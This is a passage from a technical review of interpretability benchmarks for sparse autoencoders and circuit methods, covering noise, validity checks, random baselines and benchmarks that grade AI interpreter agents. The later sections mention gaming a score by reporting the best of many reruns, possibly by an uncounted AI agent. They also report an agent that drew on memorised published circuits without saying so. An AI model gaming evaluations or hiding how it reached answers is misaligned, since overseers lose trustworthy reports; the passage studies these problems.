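The synthetic data reproduced several patterns seen in real models. For example, Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents despite reconstructing poorly, and BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs performed about equally. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each latent's contribution before choosing the next, had the best reconstruction but did poorly on MCC and F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, which made them overlap more, these SAEs reconstructed the activations even better but matched the true features less well. Their more flexible selection seems to let them exploit accidental overlap between features. Reconstruction error separated SAEs better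 than any other measure in the audit, but on the synthetic data it ranked Matching Pursuit SAEs first even though they were worse at finding features.

The synthetic setting has its own biases. Every feature is a linear direction, which may not be true of real models. The built-in hierarchy may also favour Matryoshka SAEs, which were designed for hierarchical concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features, or how much correlation and hierarchy, would be realistic. They present the benchmark as a supplement to tests on real models.

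### Comparing scores with known quality

For the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the synthetic activations, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. Chanin then built synthetic versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR. In the synthetic TPP, groups of four sibling features replaced professions. In the synthetic SCR, a feature from one tree was the target and a feature from another was the false cue. RAVEL and automated interpretability need real language, so Chanin couldn't test their validity this way.

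The table gives the rank correlation between each test's scores and the SAEs' true quality. A good test should correlate strongly with at least one of the two measures. The sparse probing figures are for tasks that combine a common feature with a feature so rare that the SAE isn't expected to learn it.

| Test | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
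| Sparse probing, k = 16 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| TPP, N = 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, N = 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing did best, but it distinguishes poorly between good SAEs. With 16 latents, almost every SAE detected single common features with more than 99% accuracy, even though their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The probe also sets its own threshold for each latent, so it doesn't penalise latents that are active too often. Sparse probing's result supports the sae-probes test only indirectly, because Chanin validated a synthetic version of sparse probing, not the 113 real datasets in sae-probes.

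At N = 10, TPP scores did not correlate with MCC and correlated negatively with F1. The correlation with MCC was higher, at 0.42, when the test used rare features that the SAEs were not expected to have learned. This is a problem for TPP, because it is meant to measure how well SAEs isolate the features they have learned.

SCR did reasonably well at N = 10, but the correlation fell to −0.31 at N = 50. Chanin also tested a perfect SAE whose latents were exactly the 4,096 most common features. Even at N = 10, it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

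One likely reason is that a perfect SAE needs only one or two latents to represent the false cue. The test deletes ten, so the other deletions remove unrelated information, perhaps including some that the classifier needs. An SAE that spreads the cue over ten latents would lose less of that information. Chanin didn't test this explanation, but it would also explain why the correlation worsens as N grows.

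Chanin also argues that SCR is unreliable because its correlation with MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across three variations of the synthetic data. In one variation, the correlation was 0.30 for SCR and 0.00 for sparse probing on single features. Chanin attributes the 0.00 to an irregular relationship between MCC and sparsity, not to a fault in the test. Each variation had only five trained SAEs, so chance could have a large effect on these correlations, and they are weak evidence against either test.

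Another experiment in the audit favours SCR. Chanin took a real Gemma Scope SAE and shuffled its latents' directions. Each latent was still active on the same texts but now had another latent's direction, so deleting it or steering with it would change the wrong thing. The shuffled SAE scored 0.857 on sparse probing, compared with 0.858 for the original, and its sae-probes and automated interpretability scores were also unchanged, because none of these tests uses the directions.

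SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero, and RAVEL disentanglement fell from 0.697 to 0.290. TPP fell from 0.046 to 0.004, but that drop isn't reliable because the scores are so noisy and each SAE had only three runs. A researcher who follows the audit's advice and drops SCR and TPP therefore needs RAVEL or another test that uses the directions. SAEBench's version of RAVEL works only with Gemma-2-2B's data, so researchers studying other models would need a different test.

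### SAEBench's claims after the audit

Karvonen and colleagues report that hierarchical SAEs lead by 30% to 40% on SCR, which is more than reseed noise alone would likely explain. At N = 20, Chanin measured an average SCR score of 0.263 with a standard deviation of 0.008, so the smallest reliable difference is about 0.03, while a 30% lead would be about 0.08. The Matryoshka SAEs also led at several levels of sparsity, so a single lucky training run is an unlikely explanation.

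It is less certain that the higher SCR scores mean better SAEs. The audit treats N = 10 as the standard setting, whereas SAEBench uses N = 20, and the correlations that count most against SCR occur at N = 50 and above. Deleting 500 latents from the synthetic SAEs removes about an eighth of the dictionary, far more than anyone would inspect by hand. At N = 20, SCR still correlated positively with MCC, though that result comes from only 15 SAEs and one seed.

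The main evidence against SCR at N = 20 is therefore that its scores fell as the BatchTopK SAEs trained, and that the perfect SAE scored low at N = 10. This is enough reason not to choose a design on SCR alone, but it doesn't show that SCR is uninformative. The case against TPP is stronger, because at small N it is very noisy and its scores don't correspond to the known features.

The evidence for Matryoshka SAEs includes both their SCR results and their results on the synthetic data, where they did best. However, the hierarchy built into the synthetic data may have helped them.

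Chanin also acknowledges that the experiments on training and discrimination use one language model, and that the validity results come from one family of synthetic data. The audit leaves out absorption and unlearning, so it provides no evidence for or against those scores. Chanin's abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning repeats the advice against SCR and TPP. Chanin's SAEBench coauthors do not appear to have published a reply.

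### The same demands on MIB

The audit doesn't cover MIB, but MIB's published results give some indirect evidence. CMD, which measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the model's, was mostly stable between the public and private test sets, while CPR sometimes changed a great deal. The two sets contain different examples, so this comparison doesn't measure noise from the random seed alone, but it suggests caution about small differences in CPR.

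MIB separates families of circuit methods well. The gaps in CMD between random rankings, node methods and the best edge methods are probably too large to be noise. But CMD leaves almost no room for the best methods to improve, because the top scores are already between 0.00 and 0.03 on several combinations of task and model. CPR still separates the leading methods, but partly by rewarding overshoot, as MAttr's very high CPR and poor CMD showed.

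The model with a built-in circuit gives a more direct check on validity. Exact edge patching did very well on GPT-2 Small but ranked the built-in circuit's true edges worse than chance, so a high faithfulness score doesn't guarantee that a method finds the right connections. This result comes from only one small artificial model, so it is hard to say how often the two measures would disagree on other models.

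In the variable track, DAS scores well above SAE latents on the position variable. The competition's two new featurizers scored too close together on RAVEL to name a winner without an estimate of the noise. Whether a low score is valid evidence against a method depends on the variable. It is informative for position, because DAS shows that a better score is possible. For the carried-one variable, a low score may mean only that the model doesn't use that variable.

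The table sets each test against the three demands.

| Test | Repeatability | Discrimination | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes | High | Best of the six audited tests, but weak for similar SAEs | Indirect support from synthetic sparse probing |
| Sparse probing | High at k = 5, lower at k = 1 | Good only for very different SAEs | Tracks known features, but good SAEs score alike |
| RAVEL disentanglement | High | Moderate, with some signal for similar SAEs | No check against known features |
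| Automated interpretability | High if the pipeline stays the same | Weak | No check against known features |
| SCR | Moderate | Good for very different SAEs at small N | Mixed at N = 10, poor at N = 50 and above |
| TPP | Low at small N on Gemma | Depends strongly on N | Poor at N = 10 |
| Reconstruction error | Same ranking across training seeds | Very high | Can favour SAEs with worse latents |
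| Absorption | Outside the audit | Large gaps between designs | Direct for spelling, unclear for other concepts |
| Unlearning | Outside the audit | Depends heavily on the layer | Direct for one subject |
| MIB circuits, CMD | Mostly similar on both test sets | Separates families, with near ties at the top | Measures faithfulness, not whether the edges are the true ones |
| MIB circuits, CPR | Sometimes differs greatly between test sets | Separates even the leading methods | Rewards circuits that overshoot the model |
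| MIB variables | Little evidence | Separates DAS from SAE latents | Depends on whether the model uses the variable |

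## How a method can score well without finding real structure

A method can score well on a repeatable test without finding anything the model learned. Random features can score well on some tests, and other tests reward information that was already in the text. A very flexible method can do the computation itself, and a researcher who tries enough variants will eventually get a good score by luck.

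### Features that the SAE never learned

Korznikov and colleagues trained three kinds of SAE whose encoder or decoder stays at or near its random starting values:

- **Frozen decoder.** The latents' directions stay random, and training adjusts only when each latent is active.
- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that determine which inputs a latent responds to stay random. Training adjusts the directions and the threshold for activation.
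- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The encoder trains normally.

They reasoned that a fully trained SAE should easily beat all three on any test that measures how well an SAE has learned the model's features. The table gives their results, averaged over three training seeds, for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

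| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

On automated interpretability, where guessing scores 0.5, the soft-frozen SAE averaged 0.88 and the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

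No single baseline in Korznikov and colleagues' table does well on every test, so the table supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that the baselines match trained SAEs. Their headline figures use a different baseline for each test, the frozen decoder for probing (0.69 against 0.72 for trained SAEs) and the soft-frozen decoder for RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). The soft-frozen SAE scores 0.659 on one-latent probing, barely above the 0.65 that single entries of the activation vector reach. The frozen decoder scores 0.554 on RAVEL, close to the 0.5 that a swap with no effect would score.

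Across three layers in two models, the trained SAEs were also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. Each SAE had only three seeds, so the lack of a significant difference in the rest is weak evidence that the trained SAEs and the baselines are equally good. On layer 19 of Gemma and on Llama-3-8B, the baselines came close to the fully trained SAEs on RAVEL, but mainly because no SAE did well. Even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 there.

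The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of

√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6

with a feature at right angles to that starting point. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 1/√2304, or 0.02, so a latent can learn to point a long way towards a real feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within the range of any latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That rules out a close match but not a partial one. When they raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which still allows an overlap of 0.31, RAVEL fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and one-latent probing from 0.659 to 0.637.

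The SAE with the frozen decoder scores well on probing because probing uses only the latents' activations, which this SAE learns normally. Chanin's audit also showed that probing scores don't depend on an SAE's directions, since shuffling them in a trained SAE left the scores unchanged.

These results show that a score of 0.88 on automated interpretability is not by itself evidence that an SAE has found the model's features. A lead over a suitable baseline is better evidence. The results don't show that SAEs learn nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of evaluation methods, not of SAEs in general. They didn't test the frozen SAEs on SCR, TPP or absorption, which may separate learned from random features better or worse.

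A second experiment used artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. The SAEs had the right number of latents and sparsity. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones.

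Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, where Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features worst. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on the same benchmark. The two teams measured the match differently and may have trained the SAEs differently, but the conflict weakens the evidence from synthetic data in favor of Matryoshka SAEs.

Researchers can guard against this by training the baselines alongside any new design. Korznikov and colleagues recommend using the same data and tests for all of them, repeating with several seeds, and reporting the gap between the new design and the baselines on each test instead of a single pass or fail. Each of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on a high-end graphics card. One new SAE and its three baselines would take about 48 hours, or 144 with three seeds each. Testing five levels of sparsity would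 raise this to 720 hours, which may be too much for a small research group.

### Language models with random weights

Another control is to train the SAE normally on a language model with random weights. Such a model has learned nothing, so any structure the SAE finds must come from the text or the network's design.

Karvonen and colleagues used this control in their Pythia-1B comparison, with TopK SAEs of about 16,000 latents on layer 10. SAEs on the trained model did much better than those on the random model on sparse probing and SCR, and slightly better on automated interpretability. The exception was TPP, where they say the scores are hard to compare because the random model's probes are less accurate.

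However, a lower starting accuracy should reduce the random model's score. Suppose the TPP probes start at 94% on the trained model and 84% on the random one, like the ordinary probes. If guessing gives 50%, accuracy can fall by 44 points on the trained model but only 34 on the random one, so dividing each score by its maximum would increase the random model's lead. A less accurate probe may still be more fragile, because more of its examples lie close to the boundary between the two answers, where a small change can flip them. This would support the reply, but nobody seems to have tested it.

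The random model's TPP score could also come from individual words. A network with random weights still carries information about which words are in the text. An SAE could have a latent for the word "dentist", and deleting it would lower the dentist probe's accuracy but not the attorney probe's. That would raise the TPP score even though the network has no learned concept of dentistry.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found signs of such word-level latents. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. One version used the weights from before training. Others replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, with or without replacing the embeddings. As a control, they also fed the trained model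 fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a token had a different vector each time it appeared.

A language model described 100 latents from each SAE. It then saw passages with certain tokens marked and judged from the description whether the marks were in the right places. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The randomised versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, so the problem seems to be worse in larger models. Karvonen and colleagues, however, found a small advantage for the trained model, perhaps partly because their judge had to pick out whole passages instead of checking marked tokens.

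Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens each latent responds to, using entropy:

H = −Σ p_t log p_t

Here p_t is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t. A latent that is active only on "dentist" has an entropy of 0. With logarithms to base 2, a latent whose activation is spread equally over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and didn't rise like this. Latents for single words are easy to describe, which probably explains their good interpretability scores.

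The SAE hasn't necessarily failed in these cases, because the words it detects are really there. But the score isn't evidence of what the model learned. Checking entropy as well takes little extra work, because the evaluator has already collected the passages. Entropy can't replace the interpretability score, though, because the noise control also had high entropy and its latents made no sense.

Random-weight controls require a second set of SAEs, and their results depend on how the weights are randomized. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, models with random weights at the same scale as the trained ones gave results closer to the trained model's than models with the original starting weights did. Some tests can't use this control because a random model can't answer biology questions or spell, so it has no unlearning or absorption score to compare.

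### Featurizers that do the computing themselves

A flexible featurizer can pass MIB's variable test by running the algorithm itself. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, a team from ETH Zürich and EPFL proves that this is possible for almost any network and algorithm. The theorem guarantees an invertible featurizer that makes every swap come out as the algorithm predicts, under five conditions:

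1. The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads the network to give it.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

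The proof treats the featurizer as a kind of lookup table. Take the earlier example of 17 + 25, with the carry swapped from 1 to 0. Because every input has its own activation, the featurizer can identify the input 17 + 25 from the activation alone, compute the carry, and store it as a feature. After the swap, it can map the features back to any activation that makes the network output 32. Such an activation always exists, and there are always enough unused ones to keep the featurizer invertible. The swap can therefore produce 32 even if the network itself never computes a carry.

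The team tested this on the Nick-and-John type of sentence with Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. The variable was whether the giver is named first or second. As the featurizer, the team trained an invertible neural network on a million swaps. It reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which goes beyond the theorem because those models can't do the task. On the largest model, an eight-layer featurizer was nearly perfect at every stage of the model's training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The accuracy of linear featurizers stayed much closer to the model's own performance.

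A lookup table that exists in theory may still be hard to learn. On a simpler task, checking whether pairs of vectors are equal, the flexible featurizer could not align a small network with one of the three algorithms, and its accuracy stayed near 50%. With 1,000 training examples instead of 1.28 million, it reached 99%, but only on those 1,000 examples.

Testing on held-out names was an effective defence. In the main experiment, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When the team tested on different names, the featurizer no longer worked on the random model. On the trained model it still scored 100%, and a linear featurizer also did fairly well. MIB's private test set for these sentences has new names and objects, so it should detect some lookup tables. New names are easy to add when the sentences come from templates, but two-digit arithmetic is harder to protect because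 there are so few numbers to hold out.

MIB's requirement that featurizers be invertible doesn't stop a method from scoring well without finding real structure, because the featurizers in the proof and the experiments are also invertible. Allowing only linear featurizers would exclude most lookup tables, but it would also miss any variable that the model stores along a curve. Linear featurizers aren't completely safe either, since they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task.

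The team recommends linear featurizers where there is good reason to expect linear features. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a featurizer's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to do this. Earlier work on probes suggests training the same featurizer on arbitrary labels to see how well it can memorise them. This would also be a useful control for the flexible featurizers in the 2025 competition.

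### Circuits that exaggerate the behaviour

A CPR above 1 means that circuits of at least some sizes favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that, for the Nick-and-John sentences on Gemma, integrated gradients reached 3.20 and the entry with improved edge selection 3.01.

In the earlier example, the full model scored "Mary" 4 higher than "John", and a circuit with no edges scored "John" 4 higher. A circuit with a faithfulness of 3.2 would then score "Mary" higher by

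−4 + 3.2 × 8 = 21.6

A lead of 4 means that the model gives "Mary" about 55 times the probability of "John". A lead of 21.6 would make "Mary" more than two billion times as likely. A circuit with a lead that large may contain the components that favour "Mary", but it leaves out others that reduce the lead in the full model, so it is a poor description of how the model reaches its answer.

This follows from the purpose of CPR, which Mueller and colleagues designed to reward components that help with the task. But a high CPR can mislead readers who take it as a sign of an accurate explanation. CMD, the distance between the circuit's behaviour and the model's, penalises circuits that exaggerate the model's behaviour, but entrants can submit different circuits for the two measures. Requiring the same circuits for both would show whether a high CPR comes with a large CMD.

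Evaluators could also cap faithfulness at 1, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues did in one comparison. For the invented curve in the circuits section, with faithfulness values of 0, 0.8, 1.2 and 1, this lowers CPR from 0.99 to 0.90. With the cap, a circuit whose faithfulness exceeds 1 no longer scores higher than one that matches the model, but it still scores just as well. Both remedies also make it harder to rank the leading methods, many of which already have a CMD close to 0.

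### Choosing the best of many tries

Noise alone can produce a good score if someone tries often enough. If a score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of σ, the expected best of n runs is

expected best = mean + c_n σ

where c_n depends on the number of runs. For independent runs with normally distributed noise, c_n is about 1.16 for 5 runs, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. The table applies this to the noise that Chanin measured by rerunning tests on the same SAE.

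| Number of runs | TPP, N = 50 | SCR, N = 10 | sae-probes, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.024 | +0.009 | +0.002 |
| 20 | +0.039 | +0.015 | +0.004 |
| 100 | +0.053 | +0.020 | +0.005 |

With 20 runs on the same SAE, the best TPP score would be about 0.039 above the mean of 0.094, an apparent gain of roughly 40%. Taking the best of 20 runs would raise a sae-probes score by only about half a percent. Karvonen and colleagues report that TPP takes about 2 minutes per SAE on a consumer graphics card after 5 minutes of set-up, so 20 runs would take less than two and a half hours even if the set-up had to be repeated each time.

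Researchers can also choose which settings to report. SAEBench trains SAEs at six target levels of sparsity and runs TPP with six values of N. With three training seeds, that makes 108 TPP scores for one design on one layer, and trying more layers multiplies the number. These scores are related, so picking the best one benefits less from luck than picking the best of 108 independent scores would. But they also differ for reasons other than noise, which gives a researcher a wider range of scores to choose from.

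Sceptical papers can have the same problem. Korznikov and colleagues tried two kinds of random starting values for some baselines and used the better kind in their main results. They then quoted the best baseline for each test. These choices make the random baselines look somewhat stronger than any one of them would alone.

The simplest defence is to choose the winner on one set of runs and report its score on new ones. Any lead that came from evaluation noise should then disappear on average. If the choice was between training seeds, the researcher has to train the design again, which takes far more compute than rerunning a test.

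### Private test sets and fixed settings

A private test set stops entrants from fitting their method to the test questions. It does much less to prevent exaggeration, because a circuit that overshoots on public sentences will usually overshoot on private ones too. It also becomes less private with repeated use, since entrants learn something about the hidden questions from each score.

MIB's private set for the colour questions has only 50 items. If a method's true accuracy is 80%, its measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 0.057. The best of 20 equally good submissions would score about 91% if their errors were independent. Similar methods tend to fail on the same items, so the actual inflation would be smaller. A larger test set or a limit on submissions would reduce it further. SAEBench has no private set, and creating one would require someone to run every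 entrant's SAE on a central server.

Fixed settings give researchers less room to choose favourable results. Publishing scores across the whole range of L0 that Karvonen and colleagues recommend would make it hard to hide that a design does well at only one sparsity. But a single fixed setting can be unfair, as SCR at N = 10 may have been to Chanin's perfect synthetic SAE. Reporting the whole range avoids this but makes it harder to say which method is best.

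### Deliberate gaming and ordinary tuning

Ordinary development work can inflate a TPP score as much as deliberate gaming does. If a researcher tries 20 small changes to an SAE, tests each once and publishes the best score, the expected gain from evaluation noise is 0.039 even when none of the changes makes a real difference. Someone who games the test by rerunning it 20 times and reporting only the best score can expect the same gain.

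Researchers also adapt circuit methods to the measures used to rank them. In the 2025 competition, Mondorf and colleagues openly tuned their mask learning to lower CMD and raise CPR, and Nikankin and colleagues used different selection rules for the two measures. The competition allowed both approaches, but a lead on a measure that guided the tuning is weaker evidence than a lead on one that didn't.

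Researchers can report how many variants they tried so that readers can allow for luck, but this defence depends on honesty. Someone gaming the test will leave that number out, and then only new data or a rerun by someone else will expose the inflated score. Independent reruns matter even more when the optimiser is an AI agent that can make hundreds of attempts without anyone keeping count.

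## Whether the benchmarks can grade AI systems that do interpretability

AI agents now do some of the investigating as well as tuning interpretability methods. An automated interpreter is an AI system that examines a network and reports what its parts do, for example that a certain latent tracks gender. People can't check thousands of such reports by hand, so a score for the interpreter would be useful. SAEBench and MIB run without human judges, but they score interpretability methods rather than automated interpreters.

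### What the suites grade

SAEBench scores a dictionary, and MIB scores a circuit or a featurizer. An entrant to MIB's circuit track can upload an importance score for each edge without explaining what any edge does. In SCR and TPP, the evaluator selects latents by their attribution to a probe. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) uses both tests and selects latents the same way.

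SCR, TPP, sparse probing, absorption, unlearning and RAVEL don't use the labels that an interpreter gives an SAE's latents. If someone shuffled the labels so that the gender latent was called "commas", the SAE's scores on these tests would stay the same.

In SAEBench's automated interpretability test, the same language model writes descriptions and predicts activations from them for every SAE, so Karvonen and colleagues can attribute differences in the score to the SAEs. To grade interpreters instead, an evaluator could keep the SAE and the predicting model fixed and change only the model that writes the descriptions.

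Using the same latents each time would help. By default the test draws 1,000 latents at random, but Chanin also ran a version with a fixed set of 1,000, so scores don't vary with which latents are drawn. Even then, the score would cover only what activates a latent. An interpreter could describe that perfectly and still be wrong about the latent's effect on the model's output.

### Putting the interpreter back into SCR

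SHIFT relied on a person to read the latents, and its first automated version relied on a language model. SAEBench's SCR has no such step, but an evaluator could restore it and use it to score the interpreter:

1. The evaluator fixes the SAE, the biased probe and N, the number of latents to delete. The evaluator also picks a pool of, say, 200 latents with a large influence on the biased probe.
2. The interpreter investigates the pool and writes an explanation of each latent. It gets no gender labels and no access to the balanced test set.
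3. A separate language model sees only the explanations and the intended task, such as telling professors from nurses. It picks the N latents that seem least relevant to that task.
4. The evaluator sets these latents to zero and calculates the SCR score as usual.
5. The evaluator repeats the deletion with N latents drawn at random from the pool, and again with the N latents from the pool that have the highest attribution to a gender probe.

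The interpreter's score is its position between the two comparisons:

interpreter score = (S_int − S_rand) / (S_attr − S_rand)

Here S_int, S_rand and S_attr are the SCR scores for the interpreter's choice, the random choice and the attribution choice. If they are 0.17, 0.02 and 0.26, the interpreter scores (0.17 - 0.02) / (0.26 - 0.02), or about 0.63. An interpreter whose explanations are no better than shuffled labels should score about zero.

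The random latents have to come from the same pool, because most latents in a large dictionary have almost no influence on the probe and a random draw from the whole dictionary would be too easy to beat. Step 3 needs a separate language model because an interpreter could otherwise guess that gender is the cue, build its own gender probe from pronouns and choose latents by attribution, without its explanations affecting the result.

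An interpreter could outperform attribution and score above 1, even though attribution uses gender labels that the interpreter lacks. In the original SHIFT experiment, the human reader did at least as well as the label-based choice.

The 0.81 correlation between scores with and without the earlier language-model judge shows that this judge had little effect on which SAEs did well. The interpreter could still matter, because the correlation compares SAEs while the judge stays the same, and a better or worse judge might have changed every score. However, Karvonen and colleagues found that the judge rated most of the latents chosen with the gender probe as interpretable, especially at an L0 between 20 and 100. Good interpreters may therefore all choose mostly the same latents as attribution does, which would make the interpreters hard to tell apart.

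Noise would also make small differences between interpreters hard to detect. With the figures above and the reseed noise of 0.008 that Chanin measured at N = 20, the difference between two interpreters would have a standard deviation of about √2 × 0.008 / 0.24, or 0.05, so a gap below 0.1 could easily be chance. Variation between runs of the same interpreter would add to this noise.

In the SHIFT experiment, 10 of the 55 deleted latents accounted for most of the effect, so an interpreter could be wrong about dozens of latents and still get a high score. A wrong explanation could also lead to the right choice. If the interpreter described a latent for "she" as "passages about family life", the separate model would probably still delete it. And because the language model never runs with the latents deleted, the score isn't evidence of how that model uses them.

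The dataset is another weakness because Bias in Bios is well known. An interpreter that sees the words "professor" and "nurse" may guess that gender is the unwanted cue before it examines any latents. The evaluator could instead plant an arbitrary cue, for example by adding a mention of a river to every professor's biography in the biased set.

### Finding a latent for a concept

Some benchmarks already grade the AI investigator directly. An early one, FIND (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), scores written descriptions of functions whose inner workings the investigator can't see. Newer benchmarks give AI agents access to a network's internals.

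*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a concept, such as text in Portuguese, and a dictionary of 131,072 latents for the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. An agent can write up to 64 texts per request and see which latents they activate, or measure particular latents on them. It then submits one latent as the best representation of the concept. Each of the 20 concepts has an expert-selected reference latent.

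The overall score averages three parts. Rank compares how prominent the submitted latent and the expert's latent are on texts that contain the concept:

Rank = 100 × 2r_exp / (r + r_exp)

where r and r_exp are the average positions of the two latents when all the latents are sorted by activation. If the expert's latent averages 5th and the agent's 20th, the score is 100 × 10 / 25 = 40. Activation measures how well the latent separates texts with the concept from similar texts without it, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect separation scores 100. Steering measures how much more of the concept appears in the model's output when the evaluator adds the latent's direction to its activations, compared with the better of two controls: no steering and a random direction.

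| Agent | Rank | Activation | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert selection | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |

The agents came close to the expert at finding latents that detect a concept, but their latents were only about half as good at producing it. Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 are effectively tied, since Kimi's overall score had a standard deviation of 1.9 over three runs.

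The search records show where agents went wrong. For Portuguese, Claude Opus 5 sensibly wrote the same sentence in three languages as a test, but submitted a latent that was more active on the English version (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). For "cat", the same agent found a latent that was active on sentences about cats, tested it on "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter", and rejected it because it was detecting the letters "cat". Both cases involve the same skill, and a single average over 20 concepts hides how unreliably the agent applied it.

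The score also depends on which latent the expert chose. GPT-5.6 Sol's latent for Portuguese separated the texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the expert's (88.8 against 85.0). It scored only 64.2 overall because its average position was about 49 times as far down the list as the expert's, which gave it a Rank score of 4. Whether this is a poor choice depends on what someone wants the latent for. The benchmark also tests whether an agent can find a latent for a given concept, which is the reverse of labelling. An agent that can find a latent for "Portuguese" might still do badly at explaining what a given latent means.

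### Explaining a circuit

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) asked agents to explain circuits. Their benchmark uses 84 small networks from InterpBench, whose circuits implement known programs. The agent receives the circuit and example inputs and outputs. It must assign each of the 163 components one of five roles, describe in words what the component does, and work out what task the whole circuit performs.

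Khan and colleagues ran their own agent, HyVE, with four models. HyVE observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it by intervening on the network. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE proposes another, up to three in total. Two language models grade the written answers, and the lower grade counts.

| Model running HyVE | Correct role | Quality of description | Correct task | Code that ran |
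|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The role scores look better than they are. One role accounts for 72 of the 163 components, so an agent that always gave that answer would score 0.44. Qwen scored 0.67 for roles but 0.25 for descriptions, which suggests that the five role categories are fairly easy to guess.

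Khan and colleagues also ran Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 31 of the tasks without HyVE's fixed procedure. It identified the task as often as HyVE did with the same underlying model (0.767 for both), but it intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other 4 it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. Task accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether an agent investigated the circuit or guessed well. HyVE scored higher than Claude Code on roles and descriptions, which are harder to guess from examples.

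Results on the small networks didn't carry over to a real model. In a test on ten components of an arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B, human raters judged 8 of Claude's descriptions correct and 2 partly correct. GPT-5.4 got 6 correct and 3 partly correct. Gemini, which had the best descriptions on the small networks, got 1 correct, 2 partly correct and 7 wrong. It often mistook components that merely contained information about the answer for ones that caused the answer. Ten components is a small sample, but the drop in Gemini's performance relative to the other two models is large.

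### Recalling a published answer

Another way to grade an AI interpreter is to compare its explanations with published ones. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) did this for six circuits, including two for indirect object identification (IOI), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, designed its own experiments and averaged about 14 tool calls per component. Its explanations matched the published ones fairly well, but a simpler system that saw a fixed set of results and answered in a single pass did about as well.

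When the researchers asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed specific attention heads in GPT-2 Small and their roles, which it had evidently learned from the published research. The agent's work didn't reveal this, because the agent never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and made mistakes. GPT-5, which judged the answers, also showed signs of knowing the circuit.

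To find out how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

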